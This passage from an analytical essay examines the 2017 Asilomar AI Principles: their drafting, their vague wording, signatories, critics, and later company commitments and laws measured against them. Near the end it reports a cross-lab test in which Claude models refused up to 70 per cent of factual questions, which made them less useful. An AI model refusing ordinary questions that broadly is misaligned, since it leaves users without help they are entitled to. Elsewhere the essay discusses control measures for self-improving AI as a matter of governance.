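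At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts and wrote detailed feedback. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported, which left 23 principles. FLI's account does not give the vote totals or list the versions that failed.

### The effect of the 90 per cent rule

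About 150 people attended, so if all of them answered the poll, 16 objectors could eliminate a version. This favours wording that people can read in different ways. Suppose half the participants expect AGI within 30 years and the other half expect it much later. A principle that endorses either forecast will get about half the votes, but one that only warns against ruling AGI out may get nearly all of them.

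Principle 19, "Capability Caution", recommends that, in the absence of a consensus, people "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he agreed with it, because as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that AI might become superhuman very soon, an idea he considered a distraction from more urgent problems, such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

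Roman Yampolskiy, a computer-security researcher at the University of Louisville, also signed. He argued that safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, by assuming AI will become as capable as possible. He and Weld endorsed the same sentence but disagreed about what researchers should do, so their signatures show only that neither ruled out very capable AI.

FLI knew the wording was loose and saw some advantage in that. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, told Gizmodo Australia, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways" when asked about principle 1, which makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of research. He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them stronger and faster. An FLI spokesperson conceded that the list was "certainly open to differing interpretations", and added that normal behaviour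 on many of these issues could already violate principles that most participants wanted to uphold (Cuthbertson, 2017, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*).

The 90 per cent rule also applied to each principle separately, so support for the whole list may have been much lower. If 10 per cent of participants rejected each of the 23 principles, the average participant would have rejected 2.3 of them, and everyone could have rejected two. Weld was "a little bit torn" about signing because he disliked the wording of many principles and thought some were much more important than others. He signed because he agreed with their spirit.

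Some controversial statements still passed under this rule. At least 90 per cent of participants accepted principle 20, which recognises that advanced AI might be a turning point for life on this planet, and principle 21, which refers to "existential risks". The 2015 letter contains nothing comparable and mentions only "potential pitfalls".

### What the list covers

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the list into three groups.

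| Group | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1–5 | The goal of research, funding, links with policy-makers, research culture, race avoidance |
| Ethics and values | 6–18 | Safety, explanations for failures and court decisions, developers' responsibility, value alignment, human rights, privacy, liberty, shared benefits and prosperity, human control, protection of civic life, autonomous weapons |
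| Longer-term issues | 19–23 | Limits on capability, the importance of advanced AI, catastrophic risks, recursive self-improvement, superintelligence for the common good |

Nineteen of the principles contain the word "should" and three contain "must". The remaining one, principle 9, makes no recommendation and only describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use. The three with "must" sound stricter, but each also includes a term that is open to interpretation. Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty. Under principle 21, efforts to reduce risks must be "commensurate" with them, and under principle 22, control measures must be "strict". FLI's account of the drafting does not explain the choice of verbs, so "must" is not a reliable sign that these three are the most important.

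The 2015 letter's only recommendation was more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Research funding is just one of the 23 principles from 2017, and most of the others concern how people build AI, use it and share its benefits. In 2015, recursive self-improvement appeared only in the paper that accompanied the letter, as a topic for study. The text that people signed in 2017 requires developers to control it.

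### Seven principles in detail

Principle 2, on funding, is the closest to the 2015 letter. It recommends that investments in AI be "accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". One of its four sample questions is how to make AI systems robust enough to "do what we want", which is almost the letter's phrase. The other three are about preserving people's resources and purpose, updating the law, and choosing AI's values and legal status. The link between investment and safety research is new, but the drafters did not suggest a ratio, so a company that spent $1 billion on AI and $100,000 on such research could say that it had followed the principle.

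Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The text is narrower than the title, since it lets companies compete as fast as they like provided that none of them cuts corners on safety. Because teams should "actively cooperate", a company that is careful on its own but never talks to its rivals does not meet the principle. Gizmodo Australia noted that AI research had no formal safety standards. Teams would therefore first have needed to agree on what counted as cutting corners.

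Lin thought this sort of cooperation depended on a shared professional culture. Doctors and lawyers have common training, licences and codes of ethics, while anyone who can write code can work on AI. Susan Schneider, another philosopher at the conference, had similar doubts about principle 4, which promotes cooperation, trust and transparency among developers. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), she called it "a nice ideal" that some organisations and governments might not follow.

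Principle 10, on value alignment, recommends designing "highly autonomous" systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Principle 6, on safety in general, requires proof only "where applicable and feasible", but principle 10 has no such exception. Taken literally, a developer who cannot give this assurance should not build the system. Probably no one could have given it in 2017, when value alignment was an unsolved research problem.

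A developer could still avoid the principle by denying that a system was highly autonomous. Francesca Rossi, who signed, wanted it to also cover systems that work closely with people, including those where a person makes the final decision. The phrase "human values" is another difficulty. Lin recalled a lot of talk at Asilomar about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. He warned that a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

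Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not identify who should avoid the race. Weld objected that it had no "operational form", because a race takes at least two participants and each can blame the other. A country could promise not to race while making its own weapons more accurate, and tell its rival to relax. The principle covers only the arms race, not the weapons themselves, whereas FLI's July 2015 letter called for a ban on some of them. Signatories had different concerns. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, said that an arms race was already under way and that its weapons would be too stupid to tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, did not want his own research to contribute to weapons at all.

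Principle 21 covers the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and requires planning and mitigation in proportion to their "expected impact". Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Lin worried about applying this formula to extreme cases, such as a worldwide catastrophe with a 0.000001 per cent chance of happening. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected impact is 80 deaths, which would justify only a modest effort. But if extinction would also prevent the births of a million billion future people, counting them raises the expected loss to 10 million lives, and the same risk now seems to justify an enormous programme.

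Principle 21 does not specify which calculation is right or who should estimate the probability. Someone who thinks AI has a negligible chance of threatening human existence can accept the principle and do almost nothing about that risk. "How could I disagree?" Weld said, although he was uneasy about the suggestion that the chance was significant.

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but it does not forbid them. Because of the word "could", the principle applies even if the developer thinks rapid growth is unlikely. However, it covers only systems "designed to" improve or replicate themselves. Suppose a company builds an ordinary programming assistant, and its engineers then use it to write most of the code for the next model. AI is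 helping to improve AI, but the company could argue that it never designed the assistant to improve itself. The drafters also did not specify who decides whether the measures are strict enough.

Principle 23 has the strictest form of the seven because it sets a condition for developing superintelligence at all. Under this principle, people should develop it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the good of all humanity, not of "one state or organization". Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious principle and expected everyone to claim that their own ethics were the best. The condition restricts the purpose of superintelligence but not who controls it, so a single company could build and own it while sincerely believing that everyone would benefit. Principle 23 therefore does not directly address Musk's worry about a small group having exclusive access.

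### Who signed

FLI's page for the principles is dated 11 August 2017, but they came out in January. Cuthbertson reported in Newsweek on 31 January that FLI had published them the day before, and FLI's newsletter of 2 February mentioned thousands of signatories. The dates on FLI's web pages are often too late. For example, *FLI Open Letters* dates the autonomous-weapons letter of July 2015 to February 2016.

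The principles now have 5,720 signatures, about half as many as the 2015 letter received. AI or robotics researchers account for 1,797 of them and other people for 3,923, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Researchers made up a larger share in early 2017, when Gizmodo Australia reported that they were 880 of nearly 2,300 signatories (38 per cent, compared with 31 per cent now).

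Press reports from January 2017 confirm that Hassabis and Musk signed the principles, so DeepMind and OpenAI each had at least one leader on the list. Cuthbertson named both men, as did a GeekWire report that Cosmic Log's *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (2017) dates to 30 January. Musk also publicised the principles on Twitter that day. Cuthbertson recalled that Musk had once described Google as the "only one" that worried him in the development of advanced AI, yet he and Hassabis, the head of Google's best-known AI laboratory, endorsed the same text.

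Neither press report names Sutskever, Altman, Legg, Suleyman or Amodei. Sutskever appears on widely circulated lists of signatories, but the evidence for the other four is weaker. They may well have signed, since the reports named only a few of the hundreds who had signed by then, but their signatures remain unconfirmed. Their attendance does not prove that they signed, because they could have supported most of the principles in the poll without signing the published list. FLI's account does not show how anyone voted.

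### Early objections

Weld, an early signatory, thought the conference had spent too much time on superintelligence and too little on the dangers of narrower systems. He gave the example of Knight Capital, whose automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. That system was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, which could not hurt anyone. Weld concluded that the immediate danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power it has to act and what limits its designers place on it. The principles are more balanced than the conference he described, since only five of the 23 are in the group on longer-term issues.

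Two other critics, Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, were more concerned about who takes part in such decisions. They discussed this later that year on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Maynard argued that organisations tend to define risk in ways that suit them. For example, the maker of a very expensive drug might call it low-risk because it has few side effects, and ignore that only rich people can buy it. Stilgoe thought decisions about technology were political as well as technical, so innovators should not make them alone. He said early carmakers could have anticipated some of the harm cars would do if they had talked to regulators and civil society.

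On this view, an invited group was the wrong body to decide what AI should be for. The Canadian academics Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan made the criticism more specific in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They named several prominent critics of the AI industry who were not at the conference, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, and argued that nobody there represented the people whom existing AI systems harmed most.

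That goes too far, since Kate Crawford attended, as did Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan also put attendance at over 1,000, although FLI's own list has just over 150 names. But the main point still holds, because a few campaigners among 150 guests are a poor substitute for the public.

Aguirre told Gizmodo Australia that FLI wanted a very diverse group but also needed the knowledge of developers who understood the systems. This is a reasonable defence of principle 22, which deals with a technical danger, but it is less convincing for the principles on sharing wealth and protecting civic life, where AI developers have no special authority. After the conference, FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invited public comments and linked to interviews with 15 researchers, some of them critical. By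 then, however, FLI had finalised the principles, and Gizmodo Australia noted that there was no procedure for updating them.

Bill Hibbard, who had written about AI safety and attended the San Juan conference, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the list should also call on developers to tell the public what every advanced AI system was for and how it worked. The principles require much less. Principle 7 covers the reasons for harm after it has happened, principle 8 covers decisions in court, and principle 4 mentions transparency only among researchers and developers.

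Hibbard thought that many effects of advanced AI would be too subtle for people to notice unaided. He imagined companies paying to influence children's opinions through the machines that taught them to talk. Without disclosure, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret ambiguous principles fairly. He said the principles on shared benefits and prosperity could in practice mean subsistence payments for people who lost their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI.

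One objection is that publishing how advanced AI works would help criminals and hostile governments build it. Hibbard answered that data mattered more than algorithms, and quoted Andrew Ng's estimate that a better algorithm gave a company only about a year's lead. Governments could also find secret projects by looking for heavy use of electricity and computing power. But a year's lead would matter if Musk was right that a takeoff might last only days. Hibbard's case is stronger for disclosing a system's purpose, which would tell the public a good deal and help a rival much less. He refused to sign because he thought signing would mean accepting the omission.

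### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

By choosing Asilomar, FLI invited comparison with the geneticists' meeting there in February 1975. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford had proposed putting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria found in the human gut. Joining DNA from different sources, known as recombinant DNA technology, alarmed other scientists and the public. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called on researchers to stop such experiments until they understood the hazards better. Blue and Hogan described the result as the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

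The 140 scientists who met the following year, along with a few lawyers and journalists, therefore had to decide under what conditions the work could restart. They recommended physical barriers and biological safeguards to contain the new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government medical research agency, turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

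No moratorium preceded the 2017 conference. FLI first called for one in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. The participants in 2017 had no obvious experiment to stop, and Aguirre said that no AI system of the time was going to "go rogue". Berg attributed the success of the 1975 meeting to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with, whereas the Asilomar Principles range from court decisions to superintelligence.

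The 1975 meeting also fell short on public participation. Critics accused the scientists of reducing a social question to one of laboratory safety, and of avoiding stricter regulation. In 2000 many of its organisers returned to Asilomar for an anniversary workshop, where participants decided that the original approach no longer suited new technologies. They thought commercial interests in genetics had become too strong for scientists to govern themselves credibly, and that future meetings would need a wider range of people. FLI invited economists, lawyers and philosophers, but also the heads of companies with a large financial interest in AI.

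Berg wrote in 2008 that once company scientists began to dominate a field, it would "simply be too late" for this kind of self-government. In the 1970s much of the research depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. DeepMind belonged to Google and OpenAI relied on private donors, so no public funder had similar influence over them.

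## What kind of commitment a signature was

No equivalent of the NIH backs the Asilomar Principles, so they are soft law, meaning rules or principles that parties endorse but no court or regulator enforces. The 2015 letter is an even weaker commitment, because it only recommends research.

### What people signed

People signed both documents as individuals. On the 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute printed an affiliation beside each prominent name, such as "Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind", but this only identified the person. Sutskever signed as a Google researcher in January 2015 and left that December to help found OpenAI. Neither company was a party to the letter, so his signature did not bind either of them.

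Signatories did not join an organisation or agree to report on their conduct, admit inspectors or accept penalties. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) checks that signatures are genuine, but the check does not cover what people do after signing. On its page for the principles, FLI invites readers to "demonstrate your support" and gives an email address for anyone who thinks it added their name by mistake. The page describes no procedure for removing a signatory who acts against the principles.

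The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was open about the principles not being binding. In its February 2017 newsletter, FLI quoted its own post about how the principles were written, in which it hoped they would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals" for the use of AI. The current version of that post omits the phrase and calls them "one of the most influential sets of governance principles". But in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), FLI again acknowledged that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

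A signatory who ignores the principles doesn't break a contract or a law, but critics can fairly accuse that person of hypocrisy, since the signature is a public statement about how developers should behave. The accusation is stronger when the text describes the behaviour clearly. FLI's 2018 weapons pledge, for example, contained an actual promise not to take part in certain work.

### Four tests for principles 5 and 22

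A rule is usable only if people know who must act, what they must do and when, and what happens if they don't.

Under Principle 5, "teams developing AI systems" should "actively cooperate" to avoid cutting corners on safety. That group is very large and includes both DeepMind and student projects. The principle does not specify whether cooperating means publishing test results, letting rivals inspect a system or just attending the same meetings. It also sets no date, so two companies could agree that cooperation was essential, put it off until they were closer to AGI, and each claim to be following the principle. It leaves open whether a company may race if its rivals refuse its offer to cooperate, and it sets no penalty for a breach.

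Principle 22 is less clear about who must act. Its subject is "AI systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate", which "must be subject to" strict measures. Most readers probably assume that the developer should impose them, but a government or an outside auditor could too. The principle is more specific about timing, because it applies once a system has a particular design and could improve or multiply rapidly. But a developer could still apply the measures before training the system, before using it internally, or only before selling it. The choice matters a great deal if a takeoff could last only days. Principle 22 has no penalty either.

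A version that passed all four tests might require a company to have an outside auditor examine any such system before using it for AI research, and to pay a fine if it did not. Participants would have had to agree on the auditor, the examination and the fine. It is hard to imagine 90 per cent of the people at Asilomar supporting every detail.

### Endorsements, company commitments and laws

California's legislature gave the principles their most official endorsement. Its resolution, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints all 23 and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and public policy. Its only instruction is for a clerk to send copies to the resolution's author. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said it would help to reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. That is an awkward reason to endorse a list that warns against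 racing, though principle 5 does not forbid competition.

Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement in 2023 with an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) lists 70 sponsors. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it 74–0 on 14 August, but it went to a Senate committee on 23 August and got no further. The full legislature has therefore endorsed the principles only once. Also on 23 August, the state formally recorded a different resolution, which backed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". CalMatters reported that this resolution committed the legislature to "examining and implementing" the Blueprint's principles in its own laws. This commitment is vague, but it goes further than an expression of support.

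Companies made firmer commitments in 2023 and 2024. The White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Inflection, the start-up that Suleyman then ran. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including xAI promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 companies that eventually signed. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and eight of the 20 had published no framework by November 2025.

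Two American states have since passed laws. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

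| Instrument | Who must act | What they must do | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 5 (2017) | "Teams developing AI systems" | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Not specified | None |
| Principle 22 (2017) | Not specified | Apply "strict safety and control measures" | When a system is designed to improve or copy itself and could do so rapidly | None |
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 named companies | Test models, share information about risks, protect models from theft, and meet five other commitments | For new models above a stated level of capability | None |
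| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 named companies | Publish a framework, set risk thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | None |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework, justify changes and report serious incidents | 30 days for changes, 15 days for incidents | Civil penalties |
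| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The White House and Seoul commitments at least partly pass three of the tests, but only the state laws impose a penalty. These laws mostly regulate what a company publishes and reports, so a company that follows its own lax framework and describes it accurately may comply.

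There is little sign that the wording of the principles passed into these later instruments, except in California's resolutions, which copied it in full but did not turn it into duties. The White House commitments share the word "self-replicate" with principle 22, which covers only systems *designed* to replicate. The commitments close that gap by including tests of whether companies' models can copy themselves. The companies also promised to join a forum for developing "shared standards and best practices" on safety, a more concrete version of the cooperation in principle 5. These similarities do not prove borrowing, since "self-replicate" is an ordinary technical term and many people had called for common standards. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments and the reporting deadlines in the state laws have no counterpart in the principles.

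### Three views of what signing achieved

Some supporters think the principles helped create shared norms. Jessica Cussins, who worked on AI policy at FLI, said in 2018 that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". She thought California's support for the principles helped establish shared values among policy-makers, researchers and others. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), was encouraged by the AI community's "strong leadership" in drafting and supporting the principles.

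Neither of them explained how a norm without a penalty could change behaviour, but game theory offers one explanation. A public list of signatures can create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose two laboratories must each choose between testing a system thoroughly and rushing it out. If both test, each gains 4 points, and if both rush, each gains 2. If only one tests, it gains nothing and the one that rushes gains 3. Let *p* be the chance that the rival tests. The expected gains are:

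- testing: 4*p*
- rushing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Testing is the better choice for a laboratory if it thinks the chance of its rival testing is above two-thirds. At 50 per cent, it will rush. If a public agreement raises its estimate to 75 per cent, it will test, even though no one can punish it for rushing.

This works only if a laboratory gains less from rushing alone than from testing together. If the gain from rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, a laboratory does better by rushing whatever its rival does, and trust does not help. A fine of more than 2 points for rushing would make testing the better choice again. Many people at Asilomar feared that the first developer of superintelligence would gain a huge advantage, a situation closer to the second case. Common knowledge may therefore be most useful for precautions that require little sacrifice and least useful near the end of a race.

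Other critics argue that **principles change little without enforcement**. According to Zhu, Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford technology ethicist, holds that ethics principles bind nobody until they become enforceable practice. Mittelstadt's 2019 paper on the subject compared AI development with medicine, which has common aims, a long professional history and ways of holding practitioners to account. Patrick Lin made a similar comparison when he discussed principle 5. Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist, reviewed 22 sets of AI guidelines, including the Asilomar Principles, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and concluded that such guidelines usually fail to change developers' decisions.

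This view fits the text of the principles well, but it does not rule out indirect effects. For example, FLI linked its 2018 grants to the principles, so the principles may have influenced which research received funding. The view is stronger as a claim about how companies behaved when they had commercial reasons to act differently.

A third group of critics accuses companies of **ethics washing**, or using ethical statements to improve their reputation or delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 after serving on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI guidelines. He thought industry encouraged debates about ethics partly to postpone regulation.

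California's resolutions offer some support for the part about reputation, because legislators made both the content of the principles and their support sound more impressive than they were. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) said that the principles were not legally binding but were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. None of the 23 principles mentions profits. The resolution itself described the 3,923 signatories who were not AI or robotics researchers as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", although anyone could sign online and FLI called them only "others".

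There is less evidence that anyone used the principles to forestall regulation. FLI, which is not an AI company, drafted them, and Musk had called for regulation at the conference where participants approved them. To show that the principles delayed a law, a critic would need an example, such as a legislator who dropped a bill because company leaders had signed. California passed SB 53 seven years after endorsing the principles, so the endorsement did not prevent regulation, but it may have contributed to the delay.

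### Do codes and voluntary commitments work?

Experiments can test part of the claim that principles change little. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just become a lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version.

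All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, mostly drawn from real cases. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, for either students or professionals.

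Hagendorff cited this experiment as evidence that ethical codes have almost no effect, but the data don't support so strong a claim. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. With only 49 and 56 people in the two groups, that gap could easily come from chance or from a real and useful effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no significant effect.

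In the Volkswagen dilemma, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to be willing. Remembering an actual disaster may influence people more than reading a principle, although the students who followed the news may have differed in other ways.

This is only indirect evidence about the people who signed the Asilomar Principles. The participants read a code that someone else had chosen and did not publicly sign it. A famous signatory has a reputation to protect and might try harder to be consistent. But the participants faced imaginary choices that had no consequences for them, whereas the head of an AI company might lose money or fall behind a rival by acting on a principle.

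*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 participating companies, using only what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple scored lowest with 13.

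The companies did best where compliance was easy or good for business. All 16 published information about what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information about risks with the government. The average score was very low for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Wang and colleagues give this average as both 17 and 23 per cent, apparently because they gave the software company Palantir no marks in one version and full marks in the other.

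A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of them did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. The seven that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing business practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, signing may be a sign that a company was already careful, and may not have made it more careful.

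The same problem makes it hard to credit the Asilomar Principles with the results. The four highest-scoring companies all now employ at least one of the seven future leaders. But Inflection, which Suleyman ran when it signed, scored only 37 per cent, while Amazon and Meta scored 67 per cent without any of the seven. Size and staffing could explain this pattern at least as well as who attended the 2017 conference.

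The White House commitments were much more specific than the principles, but the two people who independently scored each company still disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements. They had particular trouble with phrases such as "protecting children". Scorers would presumably disagree even more about whether a company had "actively cooperated" under principle 5.

Companies can also change commitments that they write themselves. Zhu traced revisions to seven developers' safety frameworks and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. OpenAI, for instance, had committed to continue enabling "external research and government access", but the next version of its framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. Where companies published explanations of their revisions, they omitted 30 per cent of the material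 changes and only partly identified another 34 per cent. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and no other person independently checked Zhu's judgements.

Even a law does not guarantee that the public will learn about such changes. Zhu found 44 material changes in the framework that Musk's xAI published in June 2026, but found no public explanation of them. SB 53 had been in force for five months. If it applied to xAI and the revision counted as material under the law, the company had 30 days to publish a justification.

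Signatories of the Asilomar Principles cannot revise the text, because FLI controls it. Apart from small differences in punctuation, the copies in California's resolutions of 2018 and 2023 match the version on FLI's website today. Readers can therefore judge the signatories' later conduct against the words they endorsed in 2017.

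## The race-avoidance and common-good principles against later conduct

Under Principle 5, AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but they may still compete. A rush of new models is therefore weak evidence of a breach. Stronger evidence would be a company shortening its tests or dropping a safety rule because a rival was close behind.

Because Altman's and Amodei's signatures are unconfirmed, critics can compare their conduct with the text but cannot fairly accuse them of breaking their word.

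### Cooperation between rivals

OpenAI made the most ambitious early promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. It warned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. It said a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

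This goes much further than principle 5, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is ahead. If OpenAI and a rival each expected to reach AGI in 18 months, neither would be clearly ahead, so OpenAI could keep competing. The promise is more useful when OpenAI has almost lost than in the close finish that Hassabis worried about at Asilomar. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked it. By September 2026 the company was announcing AGI's arrival with its own product, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

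In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common testing practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Musk's xAI was not a founder. The Forum is probably the closest the industry has come to the ongoing cooperation that principle 5 recommends, although its members fund it and it cannot delay a launch.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. They relaxed some external safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful.

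A company that tests only its own models may choose tests they do well on, while a competitor has no incentive to do so. But these models were already on sale, so the results could not delay a launch. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies kept cooperating on safety during a commercial dispute, as principle 5 recommends.

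Relations between OpenAI and Musk's company, xAI, were much worse. xAI accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, and a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, but automation does not help with dangers that people take two months to think of testing for.

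Launches also came close together. A February newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026) links to a Business Insider report that Anthropic and OpenAI had released competing models on the same day. In July, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new models from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI company. OpenAI had first limited its model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models. In both cases the delay came from the government rather than from an agreement between competitors.

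The companies' own safety rules provide more direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Principle 5 was meant to prevent this behaviour, which lets one careless company lower the standard for the rest.

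The index also grades companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, awarded the grades. The table shows the four companies in the index that employ any of the seven future leaders. It leaves out Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence, which the index does not cover.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
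|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | C− |
| xAI | F | D | D | F | F |

These four companies did well enough as a group that the conference guests do not look unusually careless compared with their competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places among nine companies, and the French company Mistral came last. But the reviewers judged against an absolute standard, and on existential safety they called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". Russell said "the capabilities race has become more extreme", according to the Future of Life Institute.

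FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral examiner. Its grades may also partly reflect how much each company disclosed. xAI did not answer FLI's questionnaire, and the five companies that did were also the five ranked highest. Answering may have improved their grades, or careful companies may be more willing to answer questions.

The index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover that summer, when OpenAI held back some of its own work. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for further testing after deciding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It held back some larger training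 runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

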